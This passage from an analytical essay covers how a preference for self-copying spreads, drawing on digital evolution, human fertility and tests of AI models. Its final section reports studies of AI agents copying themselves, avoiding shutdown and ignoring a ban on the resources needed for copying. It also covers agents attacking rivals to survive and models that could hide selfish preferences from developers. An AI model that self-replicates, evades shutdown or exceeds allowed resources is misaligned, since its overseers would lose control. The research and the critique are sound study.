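Attempts to limit copying speed in Avida can also fail. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes a case in which selection undid an experimenter's limit.

### Slower programs that beat faster ones

Speed helps a type of program spread only if enough of its copies work. Ofria and colleagues therefore multiply a program's copying rate by its copying fidelity, much as Bull and colleagues do to find a replacement rate. At the error rate they used in most of their trials, 0.75% per instruction, a 20-instruction program copies itself perfectly 86% of the time, but a 100-instruction program does so only 47% of the time. In Tierra, two communities died out after their programs had grown about tenfold in length while the error rate per instruction stayed the same. Ray thought programs of that length could probably no longer produce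 accurate copies.

Some errors are harmless, meaning they don't affect a program's ability to copy itself. If R is the chance of an error in each instruction copied, ℓ is the number of instructions and ν is the share of errors that are harmless, the probability of a working copy is (1 − R + νR)^ℓ. If half of all errors are harmless, 69% of the copies of the 100-instruction program work. A program of the same length in which every error did damage would have to copy itself about 46% faster to produce working copies at the same rate.

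A program can thus spread by copying itself faster or by tolerating mutations better. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, illustrate this with two hypothetical strains in which every mutation is either harmless or fatal. One mutation in ten is harmless in the first strain and one in five in the second, but the first copies itself 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how many working offspring each strain produces, as a multiple of what the slower strain would produce without mutations.

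| Share of offspring with a mutation | Fast, fragile strain | Slow, robust strain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 91% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The fast strain wins until about 91% of offspring carry a mutation.

The two researchers and three colleagues had tested the idea in Avida in 2001. They started two populations from each of 40 ancestors and gave one population in each pair four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, the strains that had evolved with less mutation tended to copy themselves faster. The team chose the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed. In all 12, the faster strain copied itself at least 1.5 times as fast as the slower one, and in two it was more than 10 times as fast.

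The team then made the two strains in each pair compete directly at a range of mutation rates. The faster strain won every time at low rates but died out every time at high rates, even in the two pairs where it was more than ten times as fast. In one example that Wilke and Adami plot, the slower strain began to win at about 1.25 mutations per offspring.

When mutations are frequent, a strain of programs that copies slowly can outcompete a faster one, an effect called "survival of the flattest". If a map showed every possible program as a point whose height was its copying speed, the fast strain would be on a tall, narrow peak, where almost any mutation would slow copying sharply. The slow strain would be on a lower, flatter hill, where most mutations would slow copying only a little. Frequent mutations spread a population over the area around its starting point, so its average height matters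 more than the height of its best member.

A single robust mutant can also take over an established population. Wilke and Adami report that its chance of doing so depends mainly on how well its mutated descendants do, and hardly at all on how fast it copies itself. It was less clear what made the Avida programs robust, but their code had apparently become more redundant and lost some highly optimised functions, which usually made them slower.

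The effect doesn't depend on the details of Avida. Theorists had predicted it in the 1980s for strains of almost equal speed. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) derives it for traits that vary continuously. Without mutation, only the height of a fitness peak matters, but with enough mutation, a population on a very tall, steep peak can go extinct. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a similar derivation in an appendix, but it assumes random mutation and concerns biological evolution, not self-designing AIs.

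Evidence from living things came later. In 2003 Wilke and Adami knew of no clear experiment in which a slower virus had displaced a faster one for this reason. *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones* (2012) cites a 2006 paper by Codoñer and colleagues that reported confirming the effect experimentally in subviral pathogens, which are infectious agents simpler than viruses. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) also states that researchers had since verified the effect in "biochemicals".

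Among digital minds, value drift would matter more than copying errors, but only severe drift would reverse a large difference in growth. Suppose minds with one attitude to copying leave 1.5 times as many descendants as minds with another, and 5% of the slower-growing group abandon their attitude each generation. About 37% of the faster-growing group would have to abandon theirs each generation before that group fell behind. If the faster-growing group had a 5% advantage in growth instead of 50%, a loss of less than 10% would be enough.

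A mutated program in Avida often copies itself badly or not at all, which removes it from the competition. But minds that lost a preference for copying could still compete.

Digital minds could also protect their goals on purpose. The Avida programs became robust only through chance mutations and selection, but a mind that wanted to preserve its desire for copies could arrange resets or a safety pact in its first generation.

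### Copiers that arise from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor himself, but self-copying programs can also appear by chance. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that John Koza, who studied populations of Lisp programs, noticed that random search could find some that copied themselves.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled several simple computing environments with random programs that could not copy themselves. They gave the programs no goal. As the programs ran and altered one another, self-copying programs tended to arise, with or without random background mutations.

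One of these environments, called BFF, starts with a "soup" of random strings, each 64 bytes long. The computer repeatedly picks two strings, joins them, runs the result as a single program and separates the halves again. Because a string can rewrite itself and its partner during the run, one that copies itself onto its partners can spread through the soup. The original experiments detected this by compressing the soup, which takes up much less space once most of the strings are alike.

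That method could detect copiers only after they had taken over. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that included two of the original researchers, used a test that could recognise a single copier. The test runs a program with random partners, then runs the results with new partners, for five rounds in all. It repeats this several times and counts the program as self-copying if at least 48 of 64 bytes end up the same.

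In BFF, the first copier appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, so this amounts to 5 million programs tested. Choosing completely random strings took about 29 million, which makes BFF look like an efficient way to find copiers. But most bytes do nothing in BFF's programming language. When the team made half the bytes working commands on average, random choice found a copier after only 450,000 programs. A further adjustment that helped programs line up with their partners reduced this to 94,000, about 53 times fewer than BFF needed. (The paper says roughly 25 times, apparently because it compares programs with interactions.)

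The team also tried gradual mutation, changing one byte in 200 at each step. With the adjusted mix of bytes, this produced a copier after about 1.9 million programs, still faster than BFF. With an even mix of all possible bytes, it took about 950 million. The comparison therefore depended heavily on the adjusted mix, which the researchers had designed to make copiers more likely.

But mutation alone could never fill the soup with copiers, because each program changed separately and none could write itself onto another. Knierim and colleagues found a similar result when they blocked some of the copying in BFF by cancelling interactions that joined pieces of code into combinations beyond a set level of complexity. Copiers still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under strict limits, but they no longer took over. Even when the researchers banned all copying, so that programs could only raise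 or lower the values of individual bytes, about 40% of very long runs produced a program that could have copied itself if allowed.

In BFF, it was much easier to stop copiers from spreading than to stop them from appearing, which fits Bostrom's preference for changing the conditions of competition over prevention. But the researchers' limits held because the 64-byte programs could not look for another way to spread. Minds that wanted copies of themselves could look for one.

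## Observations of human groups that prize large families

Unlike the programs in those experiments, humans have preferences about reproduction, and they pass some of them on to their children. Groups that prize large families therefore offer the closest available test of whether such a preference spreads and lasts. Hanson and Bostrom both gave the Hutterites as an example.

### The Hutterites

The Hutterites are Anabaptists who own property in common and live in farming colonies in the United States and Canada. In the mid-twentieth century, the average Hutterite woman had about nine children. Bostrom notes that Hutterites oppose every kind of birth control and see high fertility as a sign of divine blessing. Their religious belief thus led to large families, as a direct desire for descendants might have. Common property probably also raised fertility, because the whole colony paid for each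 child.

Eaton and Mayer, whose 1953 study Bostrom cites, counted 443 Hutterites in 1880 and 8,542 in 1950. The population grew 19-fold in 70 years, doubling about every 16 years. Almost all of this growth came from births, since few outsiders joined.

Some Hutterites left during those years, but the growth figures put an upper limit on how many. A mother of nine has about 4.5 daughters on average. If a generation lasted 30 years, the population grew about 3.6-fold per generation, which is a fifth less than 4.5. Daughters who died young, had no children or left therefore made up roughly a fifth of all daughters.

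The Hutterites' preference for large families weakened. Their fertility fell in the second half of the twentieth century, and by the early 2000s their families were roughly half as large. Women married later, and some couples had begun to use contraception despite the traditional ban. The decline was already under way when Hanson wrote in 1994 that the group had averaged nine children per family for a century. Selection within the group should have worked against this decline, since the most fertile families contributed the most children.

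Hutterites still have many more children than their neighbours, so their share of the population can keep growing even though a typical Hutterite couple now wants fewer children than in the past.

### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish, another Anabaptist group, have five to seven children per woman by the usual estimates, and about 85% of those children join the church as adults. A woman with six children has three daughters on average, of whom about 2.55 stay. At 28 years per generation, the group would double about every 21 years. The actual doubling time has been about 20 years.

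Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews in Israel have about 6.5 children per woman, down from about 7.5 in the early 2000s. Most people raised Haredi stay in the community. Perhaps 10% to 20% leave, though the figure depends on whether moving to a less strict form of Orthodoxy counts as leaving.

In a hypothetical population, a group with the Amish figures starts as one person in a thousand, and everyone else averages 1.6 children. If these rates held, the group would make up half the population after six to seven generations, or nearly two centuries. It would level off at about 80%, because people who left would keep replenishing the rest of the population. The formula for drift against selection predicts the same kind of ceiling for a copying preference.

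Hanson accepted that people also pick up values from outside the family, but he argued that receptiveness to such values can itself pass from parent to child. Families that resist outside influence keep more of their children, so selection should strengthen the resistance. The Amish fit this argument well because they run their own schools and speak a German dialect at home.

Recruitment can also sustain a preference that selection opposes. Bostrom mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters have sworn not to have children, so it can last only by recruiting people born to non-members. A dislike of being copied could survive among digital minds in the same way, as long as eager copiers kept producing minds open to persuasion.

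### Measuring how fertility passes to children

Most people belong to no such group, but family size still runs in families. Researchers usually describe the genetic contribution in terms of heritability, the share of a trait's variation within one population that genetic differences account for.

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. If family size correlated at 0.30 between identical twins and 0.15 between fraternal twins, doubling the difference would give a heritability of 0.3. The method assumes that both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings.

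Comparing parents with children doesn't require twins, but it can't separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. The statistician R. A. Fisher reported in 1930 that a woman could expect 0.21 additional children for each additional child her mother had, and 0.11 for each additional child her grandmother had. A woman shares half her genes with her mother and a quarter with each grandmother, so genetic inheritance would produce this halving. Doubling the first figure gives about 0.4, which was Fisher's estimate of heritability. But a family tradition that weakened by half in each generation could produce the same pattern.

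Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, collect estimates from several populations:

| Population | Heritability of fertility |
|---|---|
| Danish twins born 1870–1910 | From near 0 to 0.4–0.5 |
| Danish twins from the 1950s | Slightly over 0.25 |
| Contemporary United States | 0.33 (median) |
| Low-fertility societies, research up to 1999 | About 0.2 (average) |

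The Danish figure was near zero before birth rates fell and was highest while they were falling. Collins and Page explain that selection tends to remove genetic differences that affect fertility, but that a new environment can make other differences matter. For example, once contraception worked, a mild wish for more children could change how many a couple had. Copying technology might do the same for digital minds. Whether someone would enjoy the company of a hundred copies of herself has had no effect on how many children she has, so selection could not have made people alike in this respect.

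Other estimates are lower. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, a 2026 paper, cites a study of birth intervals that put the genetic share at about 0.15 after carefully controlling for outside influences. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between mothers' and daughters' family sizes in the nineteenth-century British upper classes, its oldest evidence. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in daughters' family sizes. In more recent data from many countries, each additional sibling is associated with about 4% higher fertility.

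Researchers disagree about whether the link between parents' and children's family sizes is getting stronger. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, describe it as substantial and growing. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after controls for social and economic factors, the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. The French data follow several cohorts to the end of their childbearing years, unlike the data in some of the studies that found a stable or rising link.

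### Models in which growth returns

If fertility is heritable, today's low birth rates might be temporary, as Bostrom's argument about evolutionary disequilibrium implies. Collins and Page tested the idea by changing one assumption in the United Nations' population projections. The UN assumed that once a country has completed its shift to small families, its fertility fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that average with an equation that animal and plant breeders use:

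change in fertility per generation = h² × S

Here h² is heritability, and S is the average family size that children grow up in minus the average number of children per woman. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average is two children per woman. But three of the four children grow up in the larger family, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5 children, and S is 0.5.

S equals the variance in family size divided by the mean. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts in which the variance equals the mean, so S is always one child, however high or low fertility is. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 in each five-year step. A country that started at 1.6 in 2010–15 would reach 2.45 by 2095–2100, close to Collins and Page's median projection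 of 2.46 for Europe. Their result thus comes almost entirely from the assumed heritability and the Poisson distribution. If nearly everyone had one or two children, S would be much smaller.

Collins and Page projected 2.21 children per woman worldwide at the end of the century, against 1.82 without heritability. World population would reach 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5% chance of levelling off before then. They acknowledged assuming that no new cultural or environmental shock would reduce fertility.

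Kolk and colleagues put culture into the model directly. As the Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014) explains, each child inherits a preference for a large or small family and meets a random group of role models. People can live as they prefer only if at least one role model already lives that way. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, adds that 80% of the population prefers small families at the start.

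In this model, fertility starts high because almost no one has seen a small family. As small families become more visible, most people choose the one they had wanted all along, and fertility falls. But they pass their preference to fewer children, so over 25 generations the minority who still want large families become the majority, and fertility rises again.

In a second version, people could adopt a way of life with no role model, some children disagreed with their parents, and new ways of life kept appearing. Fertility recovered only partly. Kolk and colleagues concluded that low fertility can last only if culture keeps producing new reasons to have few children. Both versions leave out governments, mass media and limited resources, so they are better at showing how the two forces interact than at predicting which is stronger.

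The same contest could take place among digital minds. Selection would favor minds that were eager to copy themselves, while new pursuits would keep making copying less attractive. Each new pursuit would have to appeal to minds whose ancestors had kept copying despite all the earlier ones.

### Birth rate times retention

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, objected that a correlation between mothers and daughters does not guarantee growth. In their model, women are either of a high-fertility type, with more than one daughter each on average, or a low-fertility type, with fewer than one. If no daughter of a low-fertility mother switches to the high type, the population eventually shrinks whenever

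p × F < 1

where F is the average number of daughters a high-fertility woman has, and p is the probability that a daughter keeps her mother's type.

They also give an example in which daughters can switch type in both directions. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of those daughters keep the type. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters become high-fertility. At these rates, the high-fertility type settles at about three quarters of the population, yet the population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. If retention rose from 80% to 85%, the population would grow by almost 4% per generation.

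A preference can therefore become more common in a population that is dying out. A group gains share if its birth rate times its retention rate exceeds the same figure for everyone else, and that figure may be well below replacement. The table shows how many children would have to stay in a small group for it to gain share, assuming that all children survive to adulthood, no one joins from outside and the majority averages 1.6 children.

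| Children per woman | Retention needed to keep the group's numbers steady | Retention needed to keep its share steady |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22% | 18% |
| 6 | 33% | 27% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 67% | 53% |

In 1950, three quarters of Hutterite children could have left the group and it would still have grown. The Amish and the Haredim could also lose many more of their children than they do now and still grow.

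Falling birth rates could eliminate that margin. Arenberg and colleagues examined surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births, and found that fertility was falling in all but two. They divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city. Fertility fell in every group, including those where it had been highest.

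In the United States, completed fertility fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, among both the religious and the non-religious. This reduces total growth but leaves religious women's relative advantage in fertility unchanged. Losing members is the larger problem for religious groups, since the proportion of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

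### Newer evidence

Galiani and Sosa (2025) are more optimistic about growth in *Composition Beats Collapse*. Parents in their model choose how many children to have and how much effort to put into passing on their identity. Groups with high fertility and high retention gain share until they make the total population grow. In the model, Islam becomes the world's largest religious tradition over ten generations.

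Their forecast shows the US population growing when they divide Americans by religion but shrinking when they divide them by race. The religious version uses completed family sizes, which reflect births over the past few decades, while the racial version uses birth rates from 2023, after a long decline. The religious version also assumes larger differences between groups in fertility and retention. Their conclusion that high-fertility groups gain share is more convincing, because it depends on differences between groups rather than the overall level of fertility.

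Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, looked for past recoveries from low fertility. They followed cohorts, meaning women born in the same years, because annual birth rates can rise or fall when women change only the timing of their births. Wherever cohort fertility had fallen low, it had not rebounded. Under Collins and Page's equation, selection should raise fertility by about 0.3 children per generation, so either selection has been weaker than the equation assumes or cultural change has more than cancelled its effect.

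World fertility has also fallen quickly since 2010–15, when the Collins and Page projection begins, from 2.52 children per woman to a little above 2, according to Geruso and Spears. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate in an August 2026 paper that the world probably fell below replacement this year, according to the news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. The fall shows how much cultural and economic change can do before selection has had time to respond. It doesn't refute the claim that selection raises fertility, since much of it took place in countries still moving from large families to small ones, where Collins and Page had kept the UN's method.

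In a blog post, *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson was suspicious of the idea that selection would reverse the decline now, because it hadn't done so during the long declines of ancient empires. One of the researchers behind the Collins and Page projection replied in the comments that anyone who expects culture to keep fertility low must explain how it can offset an effect that accumulates in every generation. Hanson also expected that if the Amish or the Haredim replaced everyone else, their culture would drift in turn, unless they proved better at limiting change or kept more variety and competition among cultures. The Hutterites' use of contraception suggests that even a strict and separate community can drift within a few decades.

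### How copying differs from raising children

If a woman who wants ten children marries a man who wants two, their children may inherit a preference somewhere in between. The Hutterites and the Amish limit this by marrying within the group, but a copied mind has no second parent. Arenberg and colleagues left fathers out of their main model for simplicity, which would be accurate for exact copies. In the breeders' equation, heritability would be close to 1 at the moment of copying, so a population of copies would respond to selection about three times as strongly as Collins and Page assumed for humans.

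Copies also skip childhood, when human groups have to teach their values. Amish children decide as they reach adulthood whether to be baptised, and about 15% don't join. A copy of a mind that is eager to copy itself starts out with the same eagerness. However, schooling, marriage and distance from outsiders keep most Amish in the group. A digital mind working for wages among strangers would have none of these protections against later drift. Human retention rates are therefore a poor guide to how long a copied preference would last.

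The difference in speed is greater still. Hutterite family size took about 50 years, or roughly two generations, to halve. Minds that copied themselves once a month would go through 600 generations in that time. If eager copiers started as one mind in a million, had only a 5% advantage per generation, and passed the preference on to their descendants, they would make up half the population in about 24 years. Selection could therefore make the preference common before conditions changed as much as they did for the Hutterites, though conditions might also change much faster in an economy of digital minds.

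Human data also concern a different desire from the desire to copy oneself. People who want large families usually want children to raise, and they expect those children to become people unlike themselves. An uploaded Hutterite who believed that children were a blessing might not think the same of a copy of herself, and her church would have to decide whether a copy counted as a child.

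## Tests and observations of present AI models

Humans pass on attitudes toward having children, but they can't copy themselves. Present AI models come closer to combining attitudes with copying than either humans or the programs in Tierra and Avida, which copied themselves but had no attitudes. Most present models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such a model consists mainly of a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file can run as many identical copies as their hardware allows.

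No one has documented a self-sustaining population of AI models that copy themselves without human help. People and companies do the copying, and a popular model may run on thousands of machines at once. Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differing rates of reproduction) can hold even when models don't copy themselves. If models could copy themselves, people might no longer decide which ones multiply.

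### Tests of self-copying

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in April 2025. It covers four things a model would have to do to spread by itself: obtain money and computing power, obtain its own weights, start a copy on new hardware, and keep that copy running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. A model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts would meet that standard. On the hardest versions of the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet met it on 9 of the 20.

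The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked results on 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to start copies on new hardware and keep them running.

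The Institute thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where a model would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model succeeds at each of four steps 60% of the time, independently, it will complete all four about 13% of the time. At 90% per step, that rises to about 66%, so a modest improvement on separate tasks could greatly increase the chance of completing them all. A model that could retry failed steps would do better than this, and one whose mistakes alerted its operators would do worse. The published results only cover models up to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

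Other researchers have reported complete copies. *SOCK* (2025), another self-replication benchmark, cites two studies in which Pan and colleagues observed AI agents copying themselves, avoiding shutdown and starting chains of copies. (An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run commands on a computer.) Agents built on more capable models tended to get further.

These tests mostly measured whether a model could copy itself, often after researchers told it to. By late 2025, the UK Institute had found no evidence that any model had tried to do so spontaneously.

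### How traits pass from one model to another

Exact copies inherit everything, but companies usually replace a model by training a new one instead of copying the old one. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this still counts as inheritance, because developers reuse the data, designs and training environments that worked before. He compares AI models to web browsers. Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer and built its successor, Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product.

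Selection for a particular preference may weaken when AI developers borrow each other's methods. Boudry and Friederich (2024) point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that when developers share improvements widely, lines of descent mix and natural selection has less effect. A company that adopts a rival's training method may gain the skill it wanted without the rival model's other traits. A preference for copying would spread this way only if it came with something useful.

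Traits can also pass between models without anyone intending it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called "subliminal learning". They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers, and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

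Cloud and colleagues found that this generally failed unless teacher and student started from the same base model. They gave a mathematical reason. Suppose two models start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights slightly. If the student takes a small enough training step towards imitating the teacher, on any material, its weights will not move away from the teacher's and will generally move closer. The student can therefore pick up changes in the teacher that are unrelated to the material. There is no such guarantee if the two models started with different weights.

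Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile even between models with the same starting weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to retrain a model. It leaves each original table of weights, W₀, unchanged and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, A and B:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α controls the strength of the correction, and its rank, r, determines how many numbers training can adjust. Transmission was strongest at an intermediate rank that varied by animal. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins never passed on. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights, and they didn't find it in Meta's Llama 3.1.

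The student's new preference also depended on the text before the question. In one test, the researchers trained students with an opening instruction identifying them as ChatGPT. When the same instruction preceded the question, 97.9% of their answers mentioned wolves. When the instruction identified them as Qwen instead, 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% before training.

The paper's title is broader than its experiments support. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its retraining service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA is responsible there. Both teams studied tastes such as favourite animals, not attitudes to copying. If a copying preference passed from model to model as patchily as a liking for wolves, a student might have it in some conversations but not others. It would then be hard to say what fraction of descendants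 had kept it, which is the number required to apply the formula for drift against selection.

### Differences in how readily agents copy themselves

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents would copy themselves unnecessarily without being told to copy themselves at all. In one scenario, the agent had to keep an online service's response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose, which it could do by running more copies of itself. The researchers gave each model ten trials and counted how often it made more copies than the task required. The table shows some of the results.

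| Model | Trials with unnecessary copies | Copies made in all ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38 |
| o4-mini | 60% | 32 |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning before acting | 80% | 38 |
| Qwen3-32b, without reasoning | 100% | 44 |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 66 |

All of these models made at least one copy in nine or ten of their trials, so differences in ability don't explain the results. In the same situation, some models make more copies than others, which is the kind of variation selection requires. Ten trials give only a rough idea of how large the differences are. A model that made unnecessary copies a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of making none in ten trials. How often a model overshoots can also be misleading. GPT-4o overshot only once, but judging by its total, it probably made about 20 copies that time.

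The unnecessary copying looks more like poor judgement than a preference for copies. The agents were trying to speed up a service, so their copying was instrumental. Qwen3-32b and a smaller model in the same family made fewer unnecessary copies when they reasoned before acting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make a model more confident that it has finished. The reduction is what one would expect if carelessness caused the excess, whereas a model that wanted more copies could have used the extra reasoning to justify them.

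Models that copied moderately did not always obey a ban, so a limit on copying would need enforcement even against models that seem restrained. In another version of the test, the researchers forbade the agents to use the resources that copying required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had copied itself in every trial, stopped completely, and o4-mini went from copying itself in 90% of trials to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never made an unnecessary copy, still copied itself in every trial and made the same total of 20 copies.

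Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and concluded that more than half showed a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". That description seems too strong for this scenario. Even Qwen-2.5-72b made fewer than seven copies per trial on average, which is wasteful but far from exponential growth.

### Reproduction in simulated worlds

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) simulated a population of language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid with energy sources. Moving used 2 units of energy and reproducing used 150, and agents that ran out of energy died. The agents received these rules and a list of possible actions, but no goal.

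A population of agents running on GPT-4o-mini grew exponentially over 200 steps when energy was plentiful, with few deaths. Most agents reproduced soon after they had enough energy, but a substantial minority saved up much more first. Masumori and Ikegami thought this suggested "intrinsic reproductive drives".

Masumori and Ikegami's evidence for such drives is weak. Their published sample prompt tells the agent to choose one of six actions at every step, including "reproduce", and lists the agent's descendants as part of its current state. An agent that chose at random would reproduce on about one turn in six whenever it had enough energy, and a population of such agents might also grow exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with random ones but didn't report a similar comparison for reproduction.

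The researchers also put two agents side by side with little energy and no more to collect. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when they added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. These percentages suggest that there were only six trials of each kind. If so, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the extra sentence, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in most trials and never attacked.

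Masumori and Ikegami at one point call this the first evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in such agents. But they trace the behaviour to the human writing that models learn from, and leave open whether it reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching. That writing has many characters who struggle to survive and want children, and a model might continue that kind of story whenever a prompt resembles one.

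In his 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry favours this explanation for apparent deception and blackmail by AI models. He cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, who observed that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. GPT-4o's response to the game sentence fits this view, although the sentence's lack of effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't.

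Selection acts on motives only through behaviour, so the difference between imitation and a real preference matters mainly for how long the behaviour lasts. If a model reproduces only because its prompt reads like a survival story, it may stop when the prompt changes, and it has no obvious reason to resist retraining. A better test for a real preference would leave reproduction off the list of suggested actions, make copying interfere with the agent's assigned task, and repeat the experiment with many wordings.

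### Domesticated or wild

Companies decide which models to train, release and retire, and customers decide which to use. Hendrycks argued that competition would still favour selfish AI systems. He called behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it.

Hendrycks argued that if one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it, the second company's agents will sometimes earn more because they have more options. Rivals then copy them. He also argued that companies hand over more decisions to agents because checking each one takes time and money, and that agents that make themselves hard to switch off stay in use longer. He expected AI generations to become so short that their designers' intentions would soon matter very little.

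Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and different rates of reproduction) but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dogs meet these conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. In their view, a population is domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and its traits then depend on what those humans want. By that definition, current AI models are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

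Hendrycks, like Godfrey-Smith, sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it greatly affects which traits selection favours. A model's wish to be copied can't help it spread while a company controls the copying, and a company that noticed the wish would probably try to remove it.

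A model could hide such a wish if it worked out what its developers were selecting for. Boudry and Friederich reply that only a model that was already somewhat selfish would do this, so the argument is circular. They also see no compelling reason why selfishness should build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Their reply counts against the claim that selection created the selfishness, but it doesn't rule out selfish models. Models could learn selfish tendencies from human writing, and developers who removed only the obvious cases would leave the models that hid those tendencies best.

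Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because an army could breed lethal systems just as people have bred fighting dogs. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be gravely dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. A model with all the abilities that RepliBench measures might be able to do this.

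### Many breeders

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI that can evolve. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without their control. Tierra is an ecosystem in this sense. The researchers thought that some current methods were moving toward ecosystem scenarios, and that the domestication argument was falsely reassuring.

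One proposed example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write new versions of them, and tests each version on programming problems. Boudry replies that humans still decide what counts as success because they chose the problems. None of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and pass on, are a harder case. Müller and his co-authors thought this looked more like ecology than breeding, because thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting. Boudry answers that domestication usually worked this way. Countless farmers and dog owners shaped medieval crops and dog breeds, often without a plan. He also expects breeders who want different things to produce many kinds of AI rather than one selfish kind.

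Boudry's comparison is convincing for traits that people want, but less so for side effects. Doctors and farmers who use antibiotics unintentionally select for resistant bacteria. An online platform that keeps whichever chatbot holds users' attention longest might end up with one that makes people dependent on it, even if nobody asked for that. Boudry blames such harm on human motives like profit, which may be right morally but doesn't mean that anyone controls the result.

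Müller and his co-authors noted that animal breeders select for traits like fur and milk, which hardly affect how easy an animal is to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what lets humans control animals. Boudry points out that chess programs far outplay humans and are no harder to control than they used to be. But he and Friederich had described chess programs as having no idea what they are or how they affect the world, and they expected developers to build more powerful systems that do understand these things. Chess programs are therefore weak evidence about how controllable those systems would be.

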